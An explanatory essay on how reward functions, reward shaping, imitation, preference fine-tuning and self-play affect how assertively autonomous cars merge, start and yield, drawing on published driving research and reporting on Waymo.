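### A merge in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a car is waiting to join a busy road. It loses 6 points for the delay if it waits for a comfortable gap. It could take a short gap now, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash. The best policy takes the short gap if the expected crash penalty, which is the the probability of a crash multiplied by the penalty for one, is less than 6 points.

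| Collision penalty | Expected crash cost of going | Cost of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 6 | Go |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 6 | Wait |

Going is better whenever the crash probability *p* multiplied by the penalty comes to less than 6. The highest crash probability that the best policy will accept is therefore

$$p^* = \frac{6}{\text{collision penalty}}$$

This is about 1 in 17,000 with the smaller penalty and 1 in 167,000 with the larger one. *Gap acceptance* is the choice of how small a space to merge or turn into, and here a single division determines it.

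Engineers could make the cautious car go without changing the collision penalty. They could raise the penalty for waiting from 6 points to 12, which is more than the expected crash penalty of 10. If the true crash probability in that gap was 1 in 200,000, a prediction model that estimated it correctly could have the same effect, because the expected crash penalty would fall to 5, below the original 6 points for waiting.

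The same arithmetic favours quick starts. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for every second until the car arrives. A car that moves off a second late at a green light loses a point, unless a later red light would have held it up anyway. If a brisker start loses only 0.4 points for discomfort, the best policy starts briskly. It will also move off as soon as a pedestrian has cleared its path, unless the penalty for breaking the crosswalk rule outweighs the time saved.

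A reward can favour hurrying even if it has no time penalty. Reinforcement learning usually *discounts* the future, so a point counts for slightly less the later it comes. With a discount of 1% per second, an arrival worth 100 points is worth 54.7 if it is 60 seconds away and 54.2 if it is 61 seconds away. Each second of hesitation therefore lowers the value of arriving by about half a point.

All of this describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. A crash that happens once in 100,000 merges will probably not happen in 10,000 simulated ones. If it doesn't, the policy would learn that going carries no penalty and waiting loses 6 points, however large the crash penalty is.

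Training can also make a driving policy too timid. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete reward function for highway driving. Speed has a weight of 1.5, lane centring and smooth steering have weights of 0.05 each, and a crash scores −10. The reward at each future step counts for 80% as much as the reward at the step before. In theory, this reward function favours reckless driving. If a risky move immediately raised the car's speed from 28 to 34 mph, and a crash ended the run, the best policy would accept a crash risk of about one in four.

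Yet in earlier work the same group had found that policies trained by trial and error could end up driving too conservatively in dense traffic. In the 2025 scenario, two slow vehicles box the car in, and the safe way out is to drop back and pass through the gap behind them. The first steps lower the score, so a policy that learns by trial and error rarely gets far enough through the manoeuvre to benefit from it. Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding a simple hand-written controller that demonstrated the manoeuvre.

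### Progress bonuses and reward shaping

Because crashes and arrivals are rare, engineers often add smaller rewards so that the policy can learn from every step. This is called *reward shaping*, and a common form is a bonus for each metre of progress.

A shaping bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose a merging policy is penalised 1,000,000 points for a collision and 6 points for waiting, and taking the gap carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a collision. Going loses 10 points on average and waiting loses 6, so the best policy waits. Now suppose engineers train the policy on 10-second clips and add a bonus of 1 point per metre. In one clip, a car that takes the gap covers 100 metres and a car that waits covers 40. Going now scores 100 − 10 = 90 on average and waiting scores 40 − 6 = 34, so the best policy goes. The highest crash risk it will accept has risen elevenfold, from 6 to 66 in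 a million, although nobody has changed the penalty for crashing or for waiting.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be the distance covered so far. When the car moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, it receives

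$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole drive, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the first and the last. If the potential is zero once the drive has ended, the total comes to −Φ at the starting point, whatever the car did in between. The shaping adds the same amount to every policy's score and cannot change which one is best.

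In the merge example with no discount, the car that went would collect 100 points along the way and lose 100 at the last step. The car that waited would collect 40 and lose 40. The comparison is again between 10 and 6, so the best policy waits. An ordinary progress bonus does not subtract the collected points at the last step.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Any other added reward may make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. For the safe form, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in learning speed on a simulated humanoid robot, although results depended much less on how engineers scaled the reward terms.

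### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight sanity checks to the rewards in 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 of the papers used shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the middle of its lane, one for passing other vehicles, and another for not changing lanes. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true goal or showed that it was harmless.

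One check of a reward function compares a drive in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Any sensible person would prefer the second. Nine papers gave enough detail to calculate both scores, and in seven of them the crash scored higher. An ordinary progress bonus can easily produce this result, because the car keeps the points it collected before the crash.

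Another check, like the merge threshold, compares a safe option with a risky one. The car can stay parked, or it can drive and either arrive or crash. For each of the nine rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better than driving, and compared the result with crash rates for American drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score better than staying parked.

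One argument for lenient penalties is that a beginner policy crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its realistic value as the driving gets better. Reinforcement learning after imitation takes the first approach.

All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. This is one way a designer's taste in driving can get into the weights without anyone writing it down. For example, an engineer who thinks the car looks hesitant in one set of test scenes might raise the reward's weight on progress, and that change then applies at every junction the car meets.

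These were research systems, at least one of them trained on a racing game, so the results are weak evidence about the rewards that robotaxi companies use. Rewarding progress is also reasonable in itself, since passengers want to arrive. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward in money, which would at least make the trade-offs explicit. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If avoiding a wait at a merge saved passengers 10 cents' worth of time, that would justify an added risk of death of no more than about 1 in 116 million.

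The distinction between a goal and a training aid matters for drift. If an operator decides that passengers' time is worth more and its cars merge more boldly as a result, they are serving a goal the operator chose, even though they learned the details themselves. But if the bolder merging comes from a training bonus that nobody meant to reflect the value of passengers' time, the cars have learned behaviour that nobody wanted.

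### Reinforcement learning after imitation

In 2022 Waymo and Google researchers published a large test of combining the two methods. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. They trained the policy to maximise

$$\text{expected total reward} + \lambda \cdot \text{average log-probability of the human driver's actions}$$

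The second term is behavioural cloning, and λ sets how strongly it holds the policy to human driving. In practice, the researchers alternated between the two terms, with one imitation update for every eight reward updates.

The reward contained only two penalties, which grew as the car came within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge. Lu and colleagues relied on human examples to teach everything else about good driving. They also trained a model to pick out the segments most likely to end in a collision or a near miss, and most of the policies they compared did best when trained on the hardest tenth of segments. In the results below, a failure is a segment in which the car hit something or left the road.

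| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed-loop training | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The policy that combined imitation with reinforcement learning failed 38% less often than the better imitation policy on the hardest segments, but slightly more often across all segments. It also covered only 88% of the distance. The reward penalised closeness and had no term for progress, so reinforcement learning made this policy more timid. Adding a small progress reward made the car cover much more distance without a major loss of safety, but a large one made the results worse.

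Lu and colleagues also sorted a sample of failures by type, 40 from the imitation policy and 40 from the combined policy. Other vehicles ran into the policy's car in 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of the imitation policy's. Those vehicles were replaying recordings, so they could not brake for a car that was driving more slowly than the original human driver. Another 7 of the combined policy's failures involved the wrong lane or a bad merge, compared with none of the imitation policy's. The researchers attributed a small number of failures to the reward having no term for traffic rules.

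Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the simulated road users around the car. They first trained a model to imitate recorded traffic by predicting how it moved. They then let the model control everyone in a scene for eight seconds, and penalised each road user for colliding or straying from its recorded path. A small model scored 0.49 on an overall benchmark of realism after imitation alone, 0.60 after imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and 0.32 after reinforcement learning alone.

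They also tried four weights for the collision penalty. The benchmark's collision score rose from 0.834 with no penalty to 0.863 at a weight of 2, then fell to 0.844 at 5 and 0.831 at 10, which was worse than no penalty. Peng and colleagues suspect that collisions are too rare and noisy a signal, while distance from the recorded path gives feedback at every step. If so, engineers cannot rely on a larger penalty to make a policy more careful, even though the merge formula implies that they could.

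The behaviour of simulated drivers could also affect a car that trains among them. If they always brake in time, short gaps look safer than they are.

### Two recent methods

More recent research often uses NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from recorded driving. A policy proposes a path for the next four seconds, and the benchmark scores it without letting other road users react:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5 \cdot \text{EP} + 5 \cdot \text{TTC} + 2 \cdot \text{C}}{12}$$

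NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and C for comfort. A collision can reduce the whole score to zero. Otherwise, progress has the same weight as time to collision, so a policy can make up for a smaller safety margin by making more progress.

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, trained a policy in two stages on this score. The policy chooses among 8,192 ready-made paths drawn from human driving. In the first stage, it learned to favour paths that were both close to the human driver's and high-scoring. The second stage used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains on pairs of outputs where one is better than the other:

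$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here *a_w* is the better path and *a_l* the worse one. The loss falls as the policy π makes the better path more likely, and the worse one less likely, than under a fixed reference policy. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. As the worse path in each pair, the researchers used one that closely resembled the human's but had a low safety score. This trained the policy to tell safe paths from dangerous ones that looked human.

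| Training signal | Progress | No collision | Time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 77.5 | 97.6 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Rule-based score only | 85.9 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 84.0 | 97.9 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 84.3 | 98.5 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

The policy trained only on the rule-based score made the most progress and had the worst safety margins. Shang and colleagues describe its driving as "aggressive and unreasonable". It still had a better overall score than pure imitation, because it made more progress and stayed within the drivable area more reliably, so an engineer who looked only at that score would have called it an improvement. This result is fairly direct evidence that a reward can produce assertive driving without human examples, although only over four-second paths and in traffic that could not respond.

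In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against training a policy by imitation and then fine-tuning the same network with rewards. They warn in their introduction that the policy can drift from what it learned and end up worse than it started. Their own comparison does not show this happening, since all four fine-tuned systems in it scored higher after fine-tuning.

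The alternative, PaIR-Drive, uses two separate networks. The first learns to copy human paths. The second learns to adjust a human path step by step, for example by moving left or speeding up, and a simulator scores the results. On the road, the second network would adjust the first one's path, and another model would pick the best version. An imitation policy called Transfuser scored 84.0. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score to 87.9, and PaIR-Drive raised it to 89.7.

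Both methods also raised Transfuser's progress score above the 87.4 of the human drivers in the recordings, from 79.2 to 88.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 88.1 with PaIR-Drive. PaIR-Drive's comfort score fell from 100 to 93.1. In one scene, the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The human driver and the ordinarily fine-tuned policy also brake, while PaIR-Drive changes lane and keeps going.

Rewards can also remove human faults. Lian and colleagues found that some recorded drivers in the benchmark ran a red light or drove on the wrong side of the road. The original NAVSIM score has no term for traffic lights, but a newer version does. In scenes where the human driver had scored badly on the newer version, PaIR-Drive's adjustments raised compliance with traffic lights from 70.4 to 77.5, an improvement that depended on the added term.

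### When raters' tastes become the reward

Engineers can also base the reward on people's judgements. In the usual method, raters compare two trajectories for the same scene and choose the better one. A model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the reward. The policy is then rewarded for whatever the raters like, including brisk driving they might not have asked for explicitly.

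Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, deliberately used human judgements to make a policy more aggressive. Several of them work at Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker. They started with moments when human drivers had taken over from the software, sorted by reasons such as "too conservative" and "too aggressive". They used these to identify the kinds of scene where driving style matters, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. They then used a partly automatic process, with human spot checks, to label 4,489 clips of human driving as aggressive.

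The policy proposed eight trajectories for each scene, and the reward depended only on how close each came to what the aggressive driver had done. Training made a trajectory more likely if its reward was above the average for that scene's eight. A small cloning term kept the policy near its original behaviour. As the researchers reduced that term's weight, the trajectories at first moved closer to the aggressive drives, and they became more alike.

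The researchers used pairwise comparisons only for the final test. Five professional annotators compared trajectories without knowing which model had produced them. In 75% of scenes, they judged that the fine-tuned policy matched the aggressive style at least as well as the original did, compared with 65% for a version trained by plain imitation of the same clips. The researchers had picked the 199 test scenes because the original policy's style was clearly wrong in them, so the change in everyday driving would be smaller. In the published examples, the original policy follows slowly behind people in the road or a slow vehicle, while the fine-tuned policy pulls out and passes.

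Fine-tuning can also damage a policy. After training on the aggressive clips, the imitation version's average error on ordinary driving rose from 1.04 to 1.23, while the version trained with rewards improved to 0.91.

Shang and colleagues object that this approach aligns driving style without explicitly considering safety. The reward has no collision term, so the approach relies on the aggressive human drivers having judged their gaps well. Takeovers can also make the car bolder. Any company that treats a takeover by an impatient driver as a sign of error will collect many examples of the car being too slow, and training on them will make it more assertive.

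### What Waymo says about its own training

Waymo describes an "inner learning loop" in which its Driver practises in simulation and receives "rewards or penalties based on its actions". According to Waymo, the Critic, which also supports this loop, covers safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable its braking feels. The company also uses feedback from riders and communities to identify improvements, so impatient passengers can at least indirectly influence training.

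Those topics resemble the terms of the typical reward, except that Waymo does not list progress. A robotaxi's driving policy must give some weight to progress, because otherwise the safest choice would be to stay parked. Waymo has not published its reward terms or their weights, so nobody outside the company can say how much risk its policy is trained to accept to save a few seconds.

The reward also doesn't fully determine what the car does. Waymo says its onboard validation layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws, so a policy could learn to favour a manoeuvre in simulation that the layer would block on the street.

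The link between Waymo's rewards and the bolder driving in San Francisco is an inference, though a reasonable one, because the company wanted "confidently assertive" cars and uses a training method that can produce them. Measuring the gaps that Waymos accept would not reveal the reward weights. A waiting penalty of 6 and a collision penalty of 100,000 give the same threshold as penalties of 60 and 1,000,000. The gaps would also shrink if Waymo kept its rewards fixed but improved its predictions, or turned up a progress setting like the one that Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted by hand after training.

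## Why sharing the road with people favours human-like driving

A policy trained without recordings of human driving could still learn to drive much like people, because the best move in traffic depends on what other drivers expect. For example, merging into a short gap depends on the driver behind easing off, and that driver counts on the car to finish the merge instead of stopping halfway.

### Why a cautious planner freezes

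A simple way to plan safely is to predict where everyone nearby will go, then look for a path that stays clear of them all. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this approach leads to the "freezing robot" problem in crowds. Once enough people are moving around the robot, the planner judges every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. A usable path typically exists, so the fault is in the planning.

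*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot could freeze in a crowd even if it knew everyone's exact path in advance. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed freezing on uncertainty about where people would go. Three seconds from now a pedestrian could be anywhere within a patch of ground, and with enough pedestrians the patches cover the whole floor. More precise predictions would shrink the patches but would not solve the problem.

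Suppose a car needs a 3-second gap to merge into a busy lane where the cars are 2 seconds apart. If its planner assumes the other cars won't react to it, the car won't find a gap while that spacing lasts, however well the planner predicts their movements. A human driver merges anyway, because somebody eases off when the car starts to move over.

Trautman and Krause used the term "joint collision avoidance" for the way people in a crowd make room for each other, and they built a statistical model that learns this behaviour from data. In tests on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, the model navigated about as well as the pedestrians or better. A planner that reduced the uncertainty in its predictions but did not model this behaviour was still far too cautious.

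An operator whose cars freeze therefore can't rely on better sensors or predictions alone. It also has to let the cars plan for some cooperation from other road users, as human drivers do.

### Merging as a game

Game theory can describe how much cooperation a car should count on. In this hypothetical merge, the numbers are points gained or lost, and 100 points stands for a crash.

| | Other driver eases off | Other driver keeps going |
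|---|---|---|
| Car merges | Car 0, other driver −1 | Car −100, other driver −100 |
| Car waits | Car −6, other driver −1 | Car −6, other driver 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither side would do better by changing only its own choice. Either the car merges and the other driver eases off, or the car waits and the other driver keeps going. Which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do. The car should merge only if it is more than 94% sure that the other driver will ease off. The other driver should ease off if there is more than a 1% chance that the car will merge.

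The car can settle who yields by visibly moving first. Once it has committed, the other driver loses 1 point by slowing down and 100 by continuing. Game theorists call this a leader-follower, or *Stackelberg*, game.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that takes these reactions into account, described in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. They modelled the human driver as pursuing a reward, which they estimated by *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method that infers the reward that would explain recorded behaviour. The car then chose its actions based on how it predicted this modelled driver would respond. Without being programmed to do so, it merged in front of people to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. A user study suggested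 that the car could change what people did.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* describes a later version in which the car inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go. If the other driver slows, the car can be more confident that merging or crossing is safe, and if not, it has lost very little. An onlooker would probably call this impatience. The creeping seen in San Francisco could have a similar cause, although Waymo has not said that its cars plan this way.

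*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. The main danger is that the other driver may not notice that the car has committed. If that driver is looking at a phone, the outcome is the −100 in the table. The later version of the planner reduces this risk by estimating how attentive the other driver is.

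It's also often unclear which driver leads. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, accept the leader-follower description for a four-way stop, where the first car to arrive goes first, but in a merge each driver keeps adjusting to the other. Their planner therefore looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no driver can do better by changing only their own.

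They also allowed for the fact that some drivers are kinder than others. Each driver in their model values an outcome as

$$\cos\varphi \cdot (\text{own reward}) + \sin\varphi \cdot (\text{other driver's reward})$$

A driver with an angle φ of 0° is an egoist, and one at 45° weighs both rewards equally. At −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other's loss. In the merge above, suppose the car merges only if the other driver eases off first. An egoist keeps going, because easing off loses a point. A driver at 45° eases off, because they weigh the 6 points the car would lose by waiting as heavily as their own loss of 1. Drivers ease off once φ exceeds about 9.5°, so even slightly considerate drivers would open a gap.

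Schwarting and colleagues tested the model on 92 merges recorded on a congested Los Angeles freeway. Their baseline assumed that other drivers would stay in their lanes. Treating the merge as a game between egoists reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 5%, and estimating each driver's angle from moment to moment reduced it by 25%. In one merge, the driver behind refused to make room at first, dropped back after a few seconds, and closed the gap again once the other car had merged. Merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them.

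Schwarting and colleagues concluded that an automated car has to behave as much like a person as possible so that people can predict it and respond properly. This would include driving more competitively during merges. The recordings support their model of how people merge, but the researchers tested their own car only in simulation, so they did not show that real drivers find such a car easier to predict.

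### Learning to drive among copies

If human conventions are the best way to share a road, policies should learn them without human examples. *Self-play* can test this by having many copies of one policy drive in the same simulated traffic and learn from the outcomes. Each copy's surroundings therefore change as the others improve.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such experiment, run at Apple. In a simulator called Gigaflow, one small network controlled up to 150 road users in each of 38,400 simulated worlds. Together they drove 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days of training. Each driver had its own randomly chosen reward weights, hidden from the others, so the policy had to cope with both cautious and reckless drivers.

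Without any human data, the policy learned to take turns in "zipper" merges, handle crowded roundabouts and resolve gridlock. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. Early in training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. Later, only the cars already on the right got through, and after about 90 million kilometres of practice, every car did. The finished policy beat the previous best systems on three driving benchmarks. When every simulated driver was a copy of the policy set to put safety first, the cars averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents.

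However, the reward directly encouraged the policy to follow some human rules. It favoured staying centred in a lane and penalised running red lights and stop signs. Zipper merging is better evidence that the policy learned a convention on its own, because the reward had no term for taking turns.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) at the University of Tartu in Estonia used a similar method in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* and checked compliance with individual traffic rules. They trained on a map of Tartu, with much less computing power and a network about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. Their reward penalised collisions and running red lights, but had no term for giving way at junctions or to pedestrians.

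| Test | What the trained policy did |
|---|---|
| Reaching the correct lane before a turn | Succeeded in 127 of 128 scenarios |
| Side road meeting a main road | The car on the main road gave way in 59% of scenarios |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | Stopped in 39% of scenarios |
| Pedestrian already walking across | Stopped in 14%, passed behind the person in 71%, and drove across in front in 15% |

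No cars collided in the 63 junction scenarios, even though the car with priority usually gave way. When the researchers hid the yield lines on the side roads, the outcome changed in only one scenario. The cars avoided collisions because both used the same policy, which had its own convention for who went first.

The game helps explain why the policy learned the rule about turning lanes but not the one about priority at junctions. Turning left from the right-hand lane means cutting across other cars, which is dangerous whatever their drivers expect. The reward for staying near a lane's centre probably helped too. At a junction, either car can go first without a crash if both expect the same order, so self-play doesn't favour the order that people use.

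A private convention becomes a problem when the other driver does not share it. On a standard driving benchmark, Sisask and colleagues' cars sometimes pulled out to pass while another car was coming towards them, and both cars braked and stayed stopped. The other car followed simple programmed rules, so it did not make room as a copy of their policy might have. The researchers concluded that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. The freezing robot makes almost the opposite mistake, but it also ends up stationary.

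Their network was small. A larger one might have learned more, but it would not obviously give people priority if nothing in its training distinguished the human order from any other. The Apple researchers tested their policy with simulated road users, most of which followed formulas, so their benchmark results don't show whether it could negotiate with real people. The researchers say the work needs testing outside simulation.

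### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested whether a small amount of human data could guide self-play towards human conventions. They trained a policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving (200 nine-second clips), then froze it for use as a *human anchor*. A new policy learned from scratch in self-play and was penalised for departing from the anchor's behaviour. It gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 point for colliding or leaving the road. It trained for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

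The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, putting each policy among replayed human drivers and, separately, among copies of itself. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The realism score measures how closely features such as speed and distance to other road users match recorded driving.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions, among replayed people | Left the road, among replayed people | Collisions, among copies | Realism |
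|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with human anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.725 |
| Imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 0.755 |

The anchored policy caused a third as many collisions as the policy trained by self-play alone, and its collisions were milder. In the best anchored policy, 2% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23% without an anchor. But it left the road more often, so about the same share of drives, 97%, reached their destination without any accident.

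The anchor drove poorly on its own, completing only 37% of the scenes safely. It still improved the final policy, presumably because the policy learned to avoid crashes through self-play and learned from the anchor which of many workable driving styles people use.

As with ChauffeurNet, the policy that most closely matched human driving was not the safest. When driving among people replayed from recordings, the imitation model caused more than twice as many collisions as the anchored policy.

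In this experiment, the more human-like policy drove more calmly. The policy trained by self-play alone drove through narrow gaps and finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average. The anchored policy took 6.4 seconds, kept longer following distances and gave way at intersections. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the self-play policy's haste to the discounting of later rewards. People usually want to arrive on time rather than as soon as possible. A human anchor would probably make an overly cautious policy more assertive, because it pulls the policy towards ordinary driving.

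The replayed drivers could not react, so some of the anchored policy's advantage may come from being more cautious around cars that never make room, rather than from knowing human conventions. The researchers also tested the policy with programmed drivers that could brake, and the benefit was smaller. In the 200 scenes with the most interaction, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% with replayed drivers, and from 3.8% to 2.8% with programmed ones.

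These experiments suggest that a policy can learn to drive competently without human data, but will not reliably arrive at human conventions. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) supports the first point, since its camera-based policies learned from a self-play teacher without copying human trajectories and outscored every system they were compared with. The Apple researchers rewarded their policy for following several conventions, while Cornelisse and colleagues took conventions from human driving. The two methods have not been compared fairly, because the self-play policy in the 2026 comparison had a much simpler reward than Apple's.

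### The human anchor formula

The strength of the anchor is a number that engineers choose. In the form that is easiest to solve, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}$$

Here *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*, the total reward the policy is expected to earn after taking it, and *h*(*a*) is the probability that a human driver would take it. The second sum is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the policy matches human driving and grows as the two become less alike. The weight λ sets how much this difference matters.

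At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. This means that *Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/*h*(*a*)) must be the same for every action, which gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{h(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b h(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

The policy multiplies the probability that a human would take each action by the exponential of the action's value divided by the weight. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

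Suppose 30% of people would take a certain short gap in traffic and 80% would roll through a certain stop sign. Suppose also that the reward is 2 points higher for taking the gap than for waiting, and 2 points higher for stopping fully than for rolling through.

| Weight λ | Policy takes the gap | Policy rolls through the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 30% | 80% |
| 10 | 34% | 77% |
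| 2 | 54% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 7% |
| Almost zero | 100% | 0% |

A heavy weight on imitating people preserves human habits, including unlawful ones that the reward discourages. If the weight is light, the policy follows the reward instead, merging more boldly than people do and obeying stop signs more strictly. Engineers who lowered the weight to get rid of rolling stops might therefore also get more aggressive merging.

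With this formula, an action that people never take keeps a probability of zero, however valuable it is, but a rare action can become common if it earns enough extra reward. If one driver in 1,000 makes some manoeuvre and it earns 10 points more reward than the alternatives, a policy with a weight of 1 will make it 96% of the time.

Cornelisse and colleagues reversed the divergence, averaging over what the anchor would do instead of what the policy does. Their penalty grows when the policy neglects something people do, but it does not absolutely forbid things people never do. It also preserves discouraged habits for longer. With a weight of 0.5, the policy in the example would still roll through 19% of stop signs, compared with 7% under the first formula. They used a weight of 0.075, which is hard to interpret without knowing that their reward gave only 1 point for a whole successful drive.

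*SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a much larger model of human driving, on the grounds that policies that only maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people.

### Waymo's case for predictable cars

Waymo gives a similar reason for making its cars assertive. According to Highways News, Waymo product director David Margines argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what people expect other drivers to do. He said the issue was not a trade-off between obeying the law and saving time, as the company had expected.

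The merging game supports part of this argument. A car that uses the gap promptly once the other driver has eased off avoids confusion. If it hesitates, it wastes the gap and leaves the other driver unsure what it will do. The two may then collide if the car goes just as the other driver stops waiting and accelerates.

A car can be predictable without being assertive. Once people in San Francisco knew that a Waymo would always let them go first at a four-way stop, they could predict what it would do. Predictability depends on whether the car's behaviour matches what people expect, and people can learn to expect something new. Human-like driving has the advantage when robotaxis are rare, because most drivers who meet one will treat it like any other car. In a city where people meet robotaxis every day, a distinctive but consistent style could work too.

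The argument for human-like driving is weakest where the human habit is illegal. Local drivers may expect a car to creep forward at a crosswalk, but the person crossing may not expect it and has the right of way.

Neither Highways News nor SFist printed any figures to support the claim that no trade-off appeared. A useful test would compare an assertive release with the more cautious one before it, on the same streets, counting near misses and sudden braking by other drivers as well as crashes. Comparing the whole fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers would not settle the question, because a cautious fleet might have had an even lower rate.

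### Exploiting a polite car

Assertiveness also protects a car from people who would take advantage of it. In the merging game, the other driver eases off only if the chance that the car will move in is above 1%. If drivers learn that a robotaxi never merges without a comfortable gap, that chance falls to zero and they have no selfish reason to make room. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, argued in 2018 that people may exploit automated cars that they know will yield.

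An assertive style only partly solves this problem, because a safe car must still brake when another driver moves into the space first. Margines gave the example of a Waymo that had the right of way when another car swerved into its path. The Waymo braked in time and honked, and the other driver got the space with no other penalty.

At a crosswalk, a car that visibly keeps moving will generally make a pedestrian wait, because the pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision than the passengers do. Traffic flows better and the passengers arrive sooner, but the pedestrian loses time and may be denied a legal right to cross first.

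Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post columnist who complained about Waymos at his crosswalk, tested more than 20 times whether they would stop for him. According to Slashdot's summary, they stopped about three times in ten when he took one step into the road and waited. He could make a car stop by darting into the street. The cars therefore yielded to bold pedestrians but often drove past careful ones, which disadvantages anyone who cannot or will not step out in front of traffic.

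Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward movement, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't yield. Not stopping in that case could be safer, since a car that stops alone might encourage someone to walk into the path of a car in the next lane. It also makes the Waymo's behaviour depend on how lawfully nearby drivers behave. Phil Koopman, who researches automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said the cars could instead stop conspicuously for people standing in a marked crosswalk, which might encourage other drivers to do the same.

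Under Koopman's suggestion, Waymo would use its fleet's influence to change the local convention instead of following it. Fowler's test can't show whether that would work or how many people would exploit the cars in the meantime, because he was one man at one crosswalk, measuring the cars' behaviour rather than the public's. Researchers could film the same crosswalks over several months and compare how often people step out in front of Waymos and in front of human drivers. They could also check whether drivers in the next lane stop more often when a Waymo has already stopped.

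## Which human conduct operators choose to copy

The company that runs a robotaxi decides whether to follow the local convention at a crosswalk or try to change it. It can aim for the letter of the law, what local drivers usually do, or what a careful and competent driver would do. Nobody can say whether a car that creeps at a stop sign has drifted without knowing which of these the designers wanted.

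| Situation | Letter of the law | Local average | Careful and competent driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, nobody about | Stops fully | Rolls through | Probably stops fully |
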